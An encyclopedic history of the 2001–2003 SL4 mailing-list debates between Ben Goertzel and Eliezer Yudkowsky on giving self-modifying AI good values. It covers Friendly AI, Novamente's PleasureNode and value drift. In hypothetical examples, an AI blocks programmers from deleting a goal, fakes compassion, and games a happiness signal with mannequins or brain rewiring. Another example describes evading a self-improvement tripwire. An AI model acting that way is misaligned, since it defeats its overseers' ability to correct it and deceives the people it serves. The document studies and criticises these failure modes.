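# The SL4 mailing-list debates between Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI morality, 2001–2003

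## The mailing list, the two AI projects and Yudkowsky's Friendly AI design

SL4 was a small e-mail list of the early 2000s for people who took seriously the idea of machines more intelligent than humans. Members discussed advanced artificial intelligence and the Singularity, the point at which such machines would begin to drive technical change faster than people could follow. Between 2000 and 2003, two members, Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued there about how to give good values to a machine that can rewrite its own program. Both intended to build one. The list's topics also included an open-source AI project, how the public would react to the Singularity and how to handle the media. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, Arctic Fox (2001) pointed a correspondent to recent threads on all three in April 2001.

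Goertzel was already leading a working AI project when he joined the argument. He had founded Webmind, a company that built an AI system of the same name, and was its chief technology officer. After Webmind closed in 2001, he turned to Novamente, a new design for a general AI in which knowledge, feelings and goals are nodes and links in one network. Novamente was also a business, which *Ben Goertzel*, a later biography, describes as a software company with applications in question-answering. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that planned to build its own self-improving AI but had not yet started coding.

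Their first exchanges date from October 2000. On 24 October, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) told readers outside SL4 that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on the list and had postponed a fuller discussion until each had read the other's work. Goertzel's company had just released documents on Webmind's design, and Yudkowsky had yet to deliver a section on "Friendly AI" for his paper "Coding a Transhuman AI". He already expected one disagreement, because Goertzel thought an AI would grow smarter slowly inside a human economy.

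In April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced a draft of the promised section for comment. It ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. He formally launched the finished text on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It opens with a line of praise from Goertzel, who was still listed as CTO of Webmind: "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Goertzel became a critic in the following years. By March 2002 he was drafting a book on Novamente and posting parts of it to the list. His essay "Thoughts on AI Morality" followed in May 2002, and the two men were still debating in 2003.

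Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can handle the broad range of problems people can, unlike a program that can only play chess. A seed AI is an AI that improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. Yudkowsky saw a crude ancestor of seed AI in Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could rewrite other rules of thumb, including the ones that did the rewriting. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise through self-improvement, in days or hours, from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, the rise is gradual.

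Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, and that designers should plan for one even if it was not, as an engineer builds a bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic. That choice influences the rest of the text. If the AI may become far smarter than its makers within days, a safeguard that depends on the AI being stupid, misinformed or locked up will eventually fail, and the makers may get only one attempt.

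### One supergoal

Every part of the usual one-line summary of the design, something like "be good to humans, wired in at the top", needs correcting. The easiest part to start with is "at the top".

Yudkowsky separates supergoals, which a mind wants for their own sake, from subgoals, which it wants only because it expects them to serve a supergoal. Getting into the car is a subgoal of driving to work, and driving to work is a subgoal of doing one's job. A Friendly AI has exactly one supergoal, Friendliness, his capitalised term for the property of an AI whose goals and actions are good for humans and other sentient beings. Every other aim is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness, so the AI calculates desirability backward from predicted outcomes. In one of his diagrams, an action A has a net desirability of 14.81, and a new event has an 83% chance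 of leading to A. The event gets 83% of 14.81, which is 12.29. If a change further along the chain lowers A's desirability to 10.06, the event's desirability automatically falls to 8.35.

A goal therefore has no weight unless it leads to Friendliness, so Friendliness never has to outvote the AI's other goals. The AI pursues self-improvement, for example, because a more capable AI, if Friendly, would do more good later. Yudkowsky forbids a programmer who is keen for the AI to improve itself from adding self-improvement as a second supergoal with a large weight. The programmer should instead give the AI the reason for wanting it to improve.

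Self-preservation works the same way. The AI should keep itself running for as long as it expects a running Friendly AI to do more good than a stopped one, and it has no other reason to continue. Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the text, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes a goal system that is not centred on the AI's continued existence as an end in itself.

Most exploration leads nowhere, and an AI should drop a subgoal that keeps failing, but Yudkowsky argues that the AI could still stay curious if its programmers told it what to expect. If they tell it that curiosity succeeds only about once in a thousand tries but that the successes are enormously valuable, and it starts out 98% sure of this, it takes 416 fruitless tries to lower its confidence to 97% and 6,086 to lower it to 10%. A subgoal can therefore be as persistent as a built-in drive, provided that the AI has the right belief about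 how often it will fail. This is a good answer, but it requires the programmers to know the odds at least roughly.

### What a programmer's word is worth

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI learns what Friendliness is mainly from its programmers, but they do not dictate it. The AI treats whatever they type as sensory data, like a camera reading, and weighs it by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

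Yudkowsky's example uses 100,000 possible worlds. The AI starts out 90% confident that some action X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 worlds and unFriendly in 10,000. A programmer types "X is unFriendly" by mistake in only 9 of the worlds where X is Friendly, but notices the problem and types it in 9,000 of the worlds where X is unFriendly. When the AI reads those words, it must be in one of these 9,009 worlds. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the AI is now 99.9% confident that X is unFriendly. The objection outweighs the AI's earlier confidence because the AI believes it would hardly ever read those words if they were false.

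The AI's belief that its programmers are reliable comes from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky grants that this is circular, but replies that the AI can still test the belief. An AI that hears a hundred things called "99% certain" and finds twenty of them false will begin to read "99%" as "80%". So programmers gain nothing by exaggerating for safety's sake. A deliberate lie is worse, because an AI that catches one has cause to doubt everything else the programmers gave it, including its own source code. If the AI has some independent reason to distrust its programmers, their assurances can't remove that doubt, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same thing.

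### A goal the AI can be wrong about

The phrase "wired in" is the most misleading part of the one-line summary, because of a problem that Yudkowsky illustrates with three imaginary supergoals, G1, G2 and G3. The programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the deletion, but only two if it permits it. The first outcome is better according to its present goals, so it blocks the deletion. It does not need malice or a survival instinct to do this, because any mind that takes its goals as correct by definition has a motive to defend them against the people who wrote them.

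Simply adding a rule such as "let the programmers change your goals" does not help. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer telling an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI proposes to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If the AI is then patched so that its real aim is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, it proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

Yudkowsky's own solution is external reference semantics. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside the description, and that thing is its real goal. If a future has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, then that future has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Editing the description to make it easier to satisfy would be pointless, because it wouldn't change what is Friendly. The AI would, however,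 see accepting a correction as in its own interest. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, a message of 19 February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he feared that without this extra mechanism goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where people would call them stupid and wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows both mechanisms. An AI that answers questions in a public library describes Friendliness as "giving users what they ask for" and is 90% sure that this description is right. It is considering whether to answer faster, and estimates an 80% chance that faster answers would give users what they ask for. Suppose Friendliness has a desirability of 100 and, for simplicity, success under a wrong description has a desirability of zero. Answering faster then has a desirability of 100 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 72. If staying switched on overnight adds 50 percentage points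 to the chance that the AI ever gives faster answers, staying on has a desirability of 72 × 0.50 = 36.

Now a programmer types, "We described the goal badly. Some requests harm the people who make them." The AI expects to read this in 60% of the cases where its description is wrong and in 1% of the cases where it is right. Multiplying by the prior chances gives 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 for wrong and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for right. The chance that the description is right therefore falls from 90% to 0.009 ÷ 0.069, about 13%, and the desirabilities fall with it.

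| | Before the correction | After the correction | If the AI had been certain of its description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the description is right | 90% | 13% | 100%, before and after |
| Desirability of answering faster | 72 | 10 | 80, before and after |
| Desirability of staying on, for that purpose | 36 | 5 | 40, before and after |

The correction changes the AI's confidence in its goal but not its prediction about faster answers. The last column matters most. Bayes' theorem cannot shift a probability of 100%, so an AI that is certain of its goal can fully understand the programmer's objection and still carry on. (A fuller calculation would restore some of the value of staying on, because the AI must be running to learn the right goal.) The correction adds the most value to asking the programmer what the goal should have been. In Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that asks might have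 a 90% chance of choosing correctly, against 50% for one that does not.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a programmer could attach a number to each supergoal, let certain signals raise or lower it, and call it a probability, yet still have only an ordinary set of weighted goals. Such an AI would end up pursuing the signals. This kind of evidence also runs out at what Yudkowsky calls the Bayesian Boundary. Past that point, the AI can predict everything its programmers would type, so it learns nothing new from what they actually type. It then has to act on what they would have said for good reasons, which requires some understanding of their reasons.

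### When the programmers are wrong

Yudkowsky wants the AI to acquire both its programmers' moral judgements and the causes of those judgements, which he calls shapers. One shaper is the belief that all people count equally. A deeper one is the human habit of demanding a reason before treating one person differently from another. If a programmer declares a practice moral because of a sound shaper combined with a false factual belief, the AI can keep the shaper, correct the belief and reach the judgement the programmer should have made.

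People often cannot say why something strikes them as wrong, and Yudkowsky's design uses anchors for these cases. An anchor marks a judgement whose causes nobody has fully traced, and prompts the AI to look for them. If the programmers' stated argument for the judgement fails, the AI does not drop the judgement at once, because a better argument may exist that nobody managed to put into words.

But the errors may also lie deeper than particular judgements, in the architecture of the goal system or the idea of shapers. Yudkowsky's provision for this is causal validity semantics, and his simplest illustration of it is a typing error. An AI sets out to type "friendly", and a stray "q" appears after the "r". The AI deletes the "q" because it didn't intend to type it, then continues. Yudkowsky wants the AI to view its own creation in the same way. Its programmers intended to produce a certain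 AI, and a typo, a bug or a bad piece of philosophy made the result differ from what they intended. The AI should rewrite itself as they should have written it. It should even be able to accept that causal validity semantics was a mistake.

This is the most ambitious and least secure part of the text. It rests on the principle that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky points out that the chain of causes goes back past the first humans to a universe in which nothing was valid, so applying the principle strictly would leave nothing valid, including the principle itself. He proposes using the whole network of shapers to judge its parts, as he thinks human philosophers do. He calls this conclusion "very tentative" and says he would not be surprised if it needed correcting.

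Readers evidently found the Friendly AI design hard to picture. In June 2002 Yudkowsky conceded on SL4, in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, that a practical example was overdue, and offered a dialogue in which a programmer takes an AI named Aileen through the cases where the programmer is horrified at having built the system all wrong. He explained that he had been trying to find a strategy that would work in every case he could think of. Another answer in the same discussion, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, summarizes the idea as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built," which explains more than several pages of the original do.

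### Whose good

Yudkowsky's working answer to what Friendliness consists of is volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause anyone unwanted pain, death or alteration, should try to do something about these where it finds them, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. Its beneficiaries are sentient beings in general, not only humans, and they mostly define their own good. On this view, death may not be bad in itself, only bad for anyone who does not want to die, and an AI that overrode people for their own benefit would have misunderstood its task.

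Yudkowsky attached less weight to this answer than his readers often did. He divided the problem into content (making the right decisions), acquisition (being able to learn what the right decisions are) and structure (wanting to learn them), and thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Volition-based Friendliness is content, a first guess for the AI to improve on. The guess was still current in June 2002, according to *Re: QUES: CFAI*, but Yudkowsky had replaced it by May 2004. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updates the part of the theory that describes what Friendliness is.

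Near the end, Yudkowsky does say what the AI's first guess is a guess about. He pictures a person as three layers: the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of feeling that vary along a bell curve, and the personal layer of beliefs and culture. The finished morality should rest on the first two layers and not depend on the personal layer of whoever wrote the program. He argues that if all of humanity were superimposed, selfish wishes would cancel out, because each points to a different person, while altruistic ones would add up like the light in a laser beam. He supports this with a story about two children and a candy bar, which is thin evidence for a claim about everybody. If the shared layers turned out not to agree, the AI would be looking for something that doesn't exist, and external reference wouldn't help it.

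### From the text to Novamente

Yudkowsky had separate advice for commercial projects, which could hardly build all of this at once but believed they might one day get past human level. He advised them to add each structural feature one step before the AI needs it, and to supply the tenth of the content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. He also recommended a simple safeguard for any self-improving program, however primitive, which was to count its improvements. If the program normally makes 1,000 a day and the count reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, it should page the programmers, save its state and shut down. He called this a controlled ascent and acknowledged that it was makeshift, since an AI clever enough to notice the counter would need its own reason to respect it.

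In March 2002, Goertzel sketched how the design might fit into his own AI project, Novamente. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel 2002) sums up Yudkowsky's proposal as a hierarchy with Friendliness at the top, in which the AI pursues other goals only to the extent that it believes they serve Friendliness. This summary describes borrowed desirability accurately but omits external reference. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but Goertzel thought it could imitate one. The programmers would constantly feed activation, the network's measure of current importance, into a node called MaximizeFriendliness, and would encourage the system to form links representing its other goals as special cases of that one.

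Goertzel said he had just typed the passage and had not polished it, so it would be unfair to read too much into it. Still, the two mechanisms differ. Pumping activation into a node strengthens the goal but does not make the AI treat its description of the goal as possibly wrong. Nothing in the sketch gives Novamente a reason to accept a correction to what the node means. Goertzel was concerned about a different problem, that the system's notion of Friendliness would change as the system rewrote itself.

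## Goertzel's "Thoughts on AI Morality" and Yudkowsky's reply

Two months after that sketch, Goertzel's "Thoughts on AI Morality" (2002) set out his own plan for giving an AI good values. He asks which moral systems are likely to last among AGIs, and how people can build AGIs that act on the moral system they prefer. The answers constrain each other, because builders gain little from instilling a value that the machine soon discards.

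Goertzel approaches the first question by looking at people. Almost every culture values human life, but cultures draw very different rules from that value. Most Americans accept capital punishment, for example, while many other countries consider it barbaric. Americans also condemn a woman's adultery far less than they did 150 years ago, although their biology has hardly changed. Goertzel calls the few general values "basic" and the specific moral rules that grow out of them "derived". He argues that if people with nearly identical brains disagree this much about derived values, a machine with a different kind of mind will not arrive at modern Western rules by itself. Its basic values may differ too. An AGI with the basic value "value life" might hold "value human life" only as a derived rule, much as people hold their various opinions about cows.

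The second question depends on where the AGI comes from. A copy of a human brain would start with human values, including the aggressive and selfish ones. Programs that evolve by competition might become selfish, as animals did, though Goertzel saw no reason a breeder couldn't select for compassion instead. He was most interested in engineered AGI, because he was building one. He thought it hopeless to simply program moral rules into it, since the system could delete the rules or reinterpret their wording.

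### The value dual network

Goertzel cared about the structure of a value system as well as its contents, and he took that structure from a theory of mind he had developed over the previous decade. According to his book *Chaotic Logic* (1994), every mind combines an associative memory, which links related items, with a hierarchy in which higher processes control subsidiary ones. In *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), he calls this combination the "dual network".

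The 2002 essay relies on two further properties of this network. Elements higher in the hierarchy are more abstract, and they exert control over the elements below them. For instance, the part of a mind that deals with animals in general would have a good deal of control over the parts that deal with dogs and cats. In a value dual network, basic values are near the top and derived values are lower down. Goertzel advises wiring in the top levels and teaching the rest. He concedes that real value systems are also webs, in which a basic value draws some of its strength from the rules beneath it, but he concentrates on the hierarchy.

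### Easy values, Hard values and the PleasureNode

Goertzel divides the values he wants an AGI to have into Easy and Hard, based on how easily he thinks programmers could wire them in. The Easy values are to create new patterns ("pattern" is his general word for structure or regularity), to maintain a diversity of patterns, to preserve old patterns that have proved useful, and to keep itself healthy. A programmer can write a purely mathematical measure of how well a system is fulfilling each of these at a given moment. The Hard values are to preserve life, to make other intelligent or living systems happy, and to value human happiness and existence. Nobody can write a formula for life or happiness, and a newly started AGI has no concept of either. Goertzel considers compassion, the capacity to feel indirectly what others feel, the key to getting future AGIs to treat people well.

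Goertzel lists the system's own health as a goal for a practical reason. He says an AGI could in theory do without it, because a system that saw itself doing good would value itself for that reason. This is very close to Yudkowsky's treatment of self-preservation as a subgoal. But Goertzel's team found that their early prototypes needed the goal directly. A young system has to know that using up all its memory is bad before it can work out that a crash would eventually be bad for other beings. He thought that programmers might remove the goal later. The team's experience is a fair warning about immature systems, but Yudkowsky's design could accommodate it if the programmers told the AI that running out of memory nearly always does harm.

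Novamente was to hold the Easy values through a PleasureNode, an object that loosely corresponds to the chemical and electrical signals that carry pleasure into a human brain. The system's simplest goal is to increase the node's satisfaction. Its programmers wire the node so that satisfaction rises when the system creates new patterns, knows a diverse set of them, or preserves old ones that have been valuable to it. The actions that bring the most pleasure in the next minute may not bring the most over a year, so the system must also create many complicated subgoals with no obvious connection to pleasure.

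The Hard values were difficult to build in because of timing. Programmers could not connect the PleasureNode to human happiness while the system was young, because it did not yet represent human happiness. People are born with brain circuits for reading faces, but Novamente had no equivalent. Once the system had matured and formed the concept, programmers could in principle find it and connect it to the PleasureNode by hand. Goertzel distrusted this approach. Novamente stored most concepts in a distributed way, as fuzzy sets of nodes and links together with the patterns of activity they set off, so the right concept would be hard to find. Attaching pleasure to it could also change the concept in unpredictable ways, and he expected the system to undo such a late addition as it rewrote itself.

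He therefore preferred training. Teachers would repeatedly raise the node's pleasure directly when the system was around living things or happy people. The system would also need cameras, microphones and the ability to interpret their input, which Goertzel's team had put off for at least a couple of years. Yudkowsky had already described moral training in detail. Goertzel thought training in Friendliness might be worthwhile, but wanted to spend at least as much effort on the broader lesson that life and happiness are valuable.

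This plan has a weakness beyond Goertzel's worries about finding and connecting concepts. The system seeks pleasure, and the teachers' signal produces pleasure, so a system that can edit itself has a reason to produce the signal itself. Even if it learns to value something in the world, it may learn to value the wrong thing. Yudkowsky made this point on SL4 in May 2003 in reply to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training an AI to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky argued that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal, and that the plan would appear to work until the AI had the power to make them.

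Hibbard replied, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his later post *Magical Categories*, that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures of smiling faces. But an AI could know that a mannequin is not a person and still make mannequins, if its training taught it to value the expression rather than the person. Goertzel's teachers would face the same difficulty, because rewarding an AI when people are happy also rewards it when people are smiling.

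### Is Friendliness too concrete?

Goertzel's main objection to Yudkowsky was based on the dual network. Friendliness, which he summarised as "be good to humans", was a concrete value, yet Yudkowsky placed it at the top and derived more general values from it. Goertzel believed that complex systems tend to settle into a dual network, and that self-modification would soon pull an AI's values into that form. Starting with Friendliness at the top was therefore, in his view, "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" later. He added that Friendliness to humans would be an unnatural value for a mind very unlike ours. He preferred a less ideal set of values in a form that would last.

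On 6 May 2002, in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered one part of this, the link between being higher and being more abstract. He thought Goertzel had got the idea from the Novamente manuscript, which was full of little arrows showing simpler patterns dominating complex ones. In his view, the idea confuses the structure of categories, which is about what is a kind of what (a dog is a kind of animal), with the structure of events, which is about what leads to what. A supergoal is at the top of a goal system because other things lead to it, and it does not have to be an abstract category. People want money so that they can buy dinner, so dinner is the higher goal even though money is much more abstract.

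Yudkowsky also denied that goals are usually abstract, saying that they cluster at a middle level, in what psychologists call basic-level categories. A standard example is "chair", which falls between "furniture" and "kitchen chair". People can picture a chair in general and sit on nearly all chairs in the same way, but they cannot picture furniture in general. Yudkowsky suggested that people choose goals at this level because they are easy to think about, and that humans evolved so that the regularities most useful to them fall at this level.

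Yudkowsky concluded that much of the content of Friendliness is already easy for people to think about at the basic level. He also thought an AI might grow, partly with its programmers' help, into a mind for which the key moral concepts were basic-level, even if they were not for humans. He had made a similar point to Goertzel in April 2002, when he argued that even an idea as abstract as a differential operator has perceptual correlates, in the form of abstract models and the skill of working with them. If the central concepts did remain highly abstract, he saw no great difficulty in stabilising them. The AI would need feedback on them, perhaps only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button, and known connections between them and more concrete concepts.

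The distinction between categories and events is sound, and it shows that a higher goal does not have to be more abstract. But it does not refute Goertzel, who had explicitly hypothesized that control and abstraction increase together in minds generally. Yudkowsky rejected the hypothesis, and neither man had evidence from an artificial mind. The psychology also gives Yudkowsky less support than he needs, because by his own account basic-level categories are common as subgoals, and the dispute is about the supergoal. His yes/no button works only while somebody is there to press it and the AI has reason to care about the answer.

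Yudkowsky could have drawn a better answer from his own design. Goertzel's summary of Friendliness makes it narrower than it is. Friendliness covers sentient beings in general, and the programmers' description of it is only a first guess at the real goal. A goal such as being the AI that the best possible programmer would have built is at least as abstract as "preserve life". If the top of a value system needs to be abstract, Friendliness is abstract enough, though it lacks a formula.

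### Does "more abstract" mean "more stable"?

Goertzel ranks values by how well he expects them to survive self-modification. He expects the Easy values to survive best, followed by the Hard ones, then narrower rules such as "be good to humans", and last a rule such as "abortion is wrong". He explains the ranking by how abstract the values are, but his own lists don't follow that order. He writes that keeping oneself healthy is "not intrinsically a very abstract notion", but he lists it as an Easy value. Valuing life is more general than valuing human life, but he lists both as Hard. His placement of Friendliness also changes. In one paragraph "be good to humans" is narrower than the Hard values, and in the next Friendliness is one of them.

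The Easy values are alike in that someone can write down a measure of each, which might make them more stable. A measure of new patterns depends on fewer other concepts than happiness does, so its meaning has fewer ways to change as the rest of the mind changes. This is the best argument for Goertzel's ranking, but it rests on how well the values can be defined, not on how abstract they are. It also gives the system no reason to keep the measure if it decides to pursue something else.

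His evidence from human values is weak for a different reason. A value such as "protect children" seems to last across centuries partly because it is vague enough to fit very different practices. Goertzel says that the ancient Greeks, who accepted sex with boys, broadly shared this value but interpreted it differently. An AGI could likewise keep "value life" forever while the rules it drew from that value became horrifying to people. Evolution also built some basic human values into the body, as Goertzel himself says of caring for children, and people have not been able to rewrite them, whereas a self-modifying AGI would not have this limit.

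Goertzel's attractor claim is in tension with a message he had just written on the list, which Yudkowsky answered on 3 May 2002. In it, Goertzel warned that the stability of a complex system is very hard to predict from first principles and that intuitions about it are probably wrong. That warning applies to the intuition that a Friendliness hierarchy will collapse as well as to the intuition that it will last. Goertzel did call the whole essay speculation. Two years later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) still described the survival of abstract principles as a hypothesis to test through experiments with simple self-modifying AIs. Goertzel (2008) returned to how a self-modifying system might preserve its goals, this time with equations, and cautioned that he had not proved anything.

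### What the Easy values would mean for people

Goertzel guessed that an AGI would be more likely to keep the Easy values through drastic rewriting, while the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival". If his ranking is right, the values most likely to last are those that have nothing to do with people.

An AGI with only the Easy values could create new patterns in mathematics indefinitely. It would have some reason to keep people around, since human life is a rich source of variety, but if it found a more varied arrangement of the same matter, it would favour the new arrangement. Its interest in preserving old patterns would give people little extra protection, because the PleasureNode rewards preserving patterns that have been of value to the system, so people would be safe only while they were useful. Goertzel warned that a system might become superhumanly intelligent without learning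 to tell whether a person was happy, "let alone a mouse", and might care about algorithms, weather data and other AGIs instead.

Goertzel went further in his 2004 essay, which considers a principle of Joyous Growth. The principle is to maximise both happiness and growth, meaning the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. It combines a Hard value with a roughly Easy one, so it should be kinder to people than the Easy values alone. Even so, Goertzel calls it "definitely not Friendly" in Yudkowsky's sense, because humans are far from maximally happy and an AI following the principle could painlessly replace them with better minds.

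Goertzel's remedy was to add choice as a third value, which gives the AI a reason to let existing beings decide their own future. Compassion, a basic value in 2002, now followed from happiness, growth and choice. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, so choice is not an absolute right. In a conflict between a human and a superintelligence, the AI would rarely side with the human.

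Goertzel kept changing his list of values. In 2004, a reader named Philip Sutton pointed out that it left out preserving what already exists. Goertzel replied that he saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past, although preserving useful patterns had been one of his Easy values two years earlier. He returned to the question in 2015 in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, which concerns OpenCog, a later AGI platform. The top-level goals he proposed, in the version published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, are Joy, Growth, Choice and Continuity, which means the persistence of patterns over time. Joy and Choice refer to sentient beings across the universe, so Goertzel had put concepts that an AI must learn at the top level. In 2002 he had wanted the values there to be ones that programmers could define from the start.

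### Whose values

In the 2002 essay, Goertzel calls his list of values a "Ben Goertzel" value system and defines a positive force in the universe as one that agrees with it. He knew that people he respected held other values, and he thought much of his argument would work with a different list. But under his plan, a programmer would still choose some values and build them in.

Yudkowsky thought this was the central mistake to avoid. In his message of 17 June 2002, he wrote that "Creating Friendly AI" was meant to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?", and that readers had misunderstood this as the question of how to stop AIs from killing people. He wanted a strategy that would lead any competent team to the same good AI, whatever the team believed at the start.

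Yudkowsky gave two reasons. The first was that a seed AI might last forever or make choices with permanent effects, so if the outcome depended delicately on its makers, any flaw in them would endanger everyone. The second was fairness. He argued that the programmers stand in for humanity and would be stealing the future if they marked it with their own morality. They should choose only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing another group follow. Yudkowsky called this the Law of Programmer Symmetry and tried to apply it to himself. His earlier morality had centred on life, truth and joy, but he had come to put freedom first because people may legitimately disagree about the other three. He was now inclined to let a Friendly AI have moral views of its own as well, but only if it could not get them directly from him.

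The AI would do this by examining shapers, the causes behind its programmers' judgements. It might find that one shaper of a programmer's moral judgement, the pleasure of helping others, is an emotion common to all humans. It could then replace the programmer's own level of that emotion with a typical or maximal one and see what morality results. If the programmers recognise the result as more altruistic than their own morality, the AI has grounds for treating altruism, rather than their statements, as the source of the morality.

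Eugen Leitl doubted that this would remove the programmer's influence. On the Extropians list, another futurist forum, he told Yudkowsky that an AI Yudkowsky made would be "most assuredly yours". Yudkowsky replied on 9 June 2002 that a Friendly AI should have no special reason to listen to its maker over Leitl if Leitl was the saner of the two. Yudkowsky held to this view, and in the later post *What I Think, If Not Why* he complained that people still thought he wanted programmers to build their personal philosophies into an AI.

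Goertzel made his most effective criticism in 2004. By then Yudkowsky was using the word "humane" for what humans wish they were, and Goertzel asked how anyone would add up the wishes of people who disagree. He noted that most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, while he thought it ethically undesirable and did not want to pass it on to an AGI. Appealing to what people would wish if they were wiser does not solve the problem, because someone must first say what counts as wiser. Goertzel presented this as a criticism of a theory resembling Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had told him that an earlier draft misrepresented his theory.

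The example about God is weaker than the general point. Under Yudkowsky's June 2002 account, the AI settles questions of fact with its own best model of the world, so it would not inherit a belief in God just because most people have one. But the programmers still have to judge what counts as wiser, because they decide whether a changed morality is an improvement and when the AI's moral judgement is good enough to launch it. A team that admired obedience more than altruism might approve different changes at each step. Yudkowsky's strategy makes the result depend less on the programmers' beliefs, but it still depends on what they can recognise as better.

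Goertzel did not want to impose his list alone. At the end of the 2004 essay, he hoped that a broad group of people would choose the guiding principle, although he doubted that American-style democracy was the best way to do it.

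## Whether an AI's values would survive its own rewriting

Value drift is a gradual change in what an AI values, or in what its value concepts mean, as it modifies itself. Goertzel discussed his first version of the problem on SL4 in 2000, though it didn't involve a change in any AI's values. He was still working on the problem in 2026.

### Selfish newcomers and indifferent descendants

On 1 October 2000 Goertzel posted an excerpt from a forthcoming book about a future society of Webminds. A programmer could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise whenever it sensed that those around it were happy. Goertzel thought that Webminds with no other motive would become "a community of morons" supporting one another in their ignorance. But if they also enjoyed creating patterns and satisfying users, and paid each other for intelligent answers, compassion would make the community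 more intelligent, because each would want to give the others its best answers. His company's simulations supported this, although it had not yet built a large network of Webminds.

Then somebody introduces a selfish Webmind. It has an advantage over its compassionate neighbours, so other people release more like it, and the compassionate society dissolves. Goertzel rejected a global authority that would admit only compassionate Webminds, because nobody controls the Internet. He proposed instead that compassionate Webminds ostracise selfish ones, refusing to deal with them even at the expense of short-term gains, so that selfishness would stop being a good strategy.

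Selfish Webminds would be hard to identify because they would learn to fake the signs of compassion, while some compassionate ones would look selfish by accident and be shunned. Goertzel thought greater intelligence would not help much, because it improves deception as well as detection. He put his hope in adaptability. In a decade or so, Webminds might rewrite their own code, and any that found themselves inclined to violence could remove the inclination. In his later versions of the argument, the danger comes from this same ability to rewrite oneself.

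The next version appears in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Goertzel posted on 28 January in his online diary, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001). Goertzel granted that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy, since they would not have evolved among predators or fought for mates. But he guessed that indifference to humans might be "an inexorable attractor", a state that AIs would approach wherever they began. He based this on his experience with genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by copying the most successful candidates with random changes. In his experiments, the starting population hardly mattered. The candidates ended up in states with large basins of attraction, meaning that many starting points led to them. If indifference had a larger basin than warmth, random variation would soon lead AIs to indifference.

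Yudkowsky replied that evolution needs imperfect replication. He said it was not clear that a Friendly AI would want to copy itself. If it did, it would have no reason to let Friendliness change in the copies, and if it foresaw that copying would lead to cutthroat competition, it would rule out copying as unFriendly.

Goertzel answered that a mind can expand to fill the available hardware, and change in the process, without making any copies, and that the wish to improve is itself a motive for imperfect copying. He imagined an "AI #74" that suspects a certain change would make it smarter but can't predict the results in detail, so it makes a clone with the change and watches what happens. He expected AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people, until friendliness to humans was "number 5,347 on their priority list", but he did not expect them to attack people. Yudkowsky suggested that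 designers control the selection, so that the first AIs able to replicate unaided would want Friendly offspring. Goertzel thought those first AIs probably would, but doubted that their descendants 99 generations later still would.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm changes its candidates blindly and an external test decides which survive, whereas AI #74 chooses both the change and the test. The danger is that it tests the clone for the wrong thing. Engineers have since built programs that work much like AI #74. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts from a single coding agent and repeatedly generates and evaluates modified variants of it (*HyperAgents*, 2026). It keeps the variants in a growing tree so that several lines of descent can develop in parallel (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Because the evaluation is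 a coding task, the process selects for coding ability, and any other change can go unnoticed unless someone adds a test for it. A test for values would be much harder to write. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel accepts that a mind cannot fully evaluate what it would become after transforming itself.

### A small error in judging Friendliness

By March 2002 the argument no longer depended on a population. In his Novamente post of 8 March, Goertzel sketched an imitation of Yudkowsky's goal hierarchy and asked whether such a hierarchy would last. As Goertzel understood Yudkowsky, an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself to increase Friendliness, so its modifications will very probably be Friendly.

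Stephen Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in 2008. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues summarise it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), goal preservation is a fundamental drive of any intelligent system, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. This gives the AI a motive to keep its goals, but Goertzel doubted that it would be able to.

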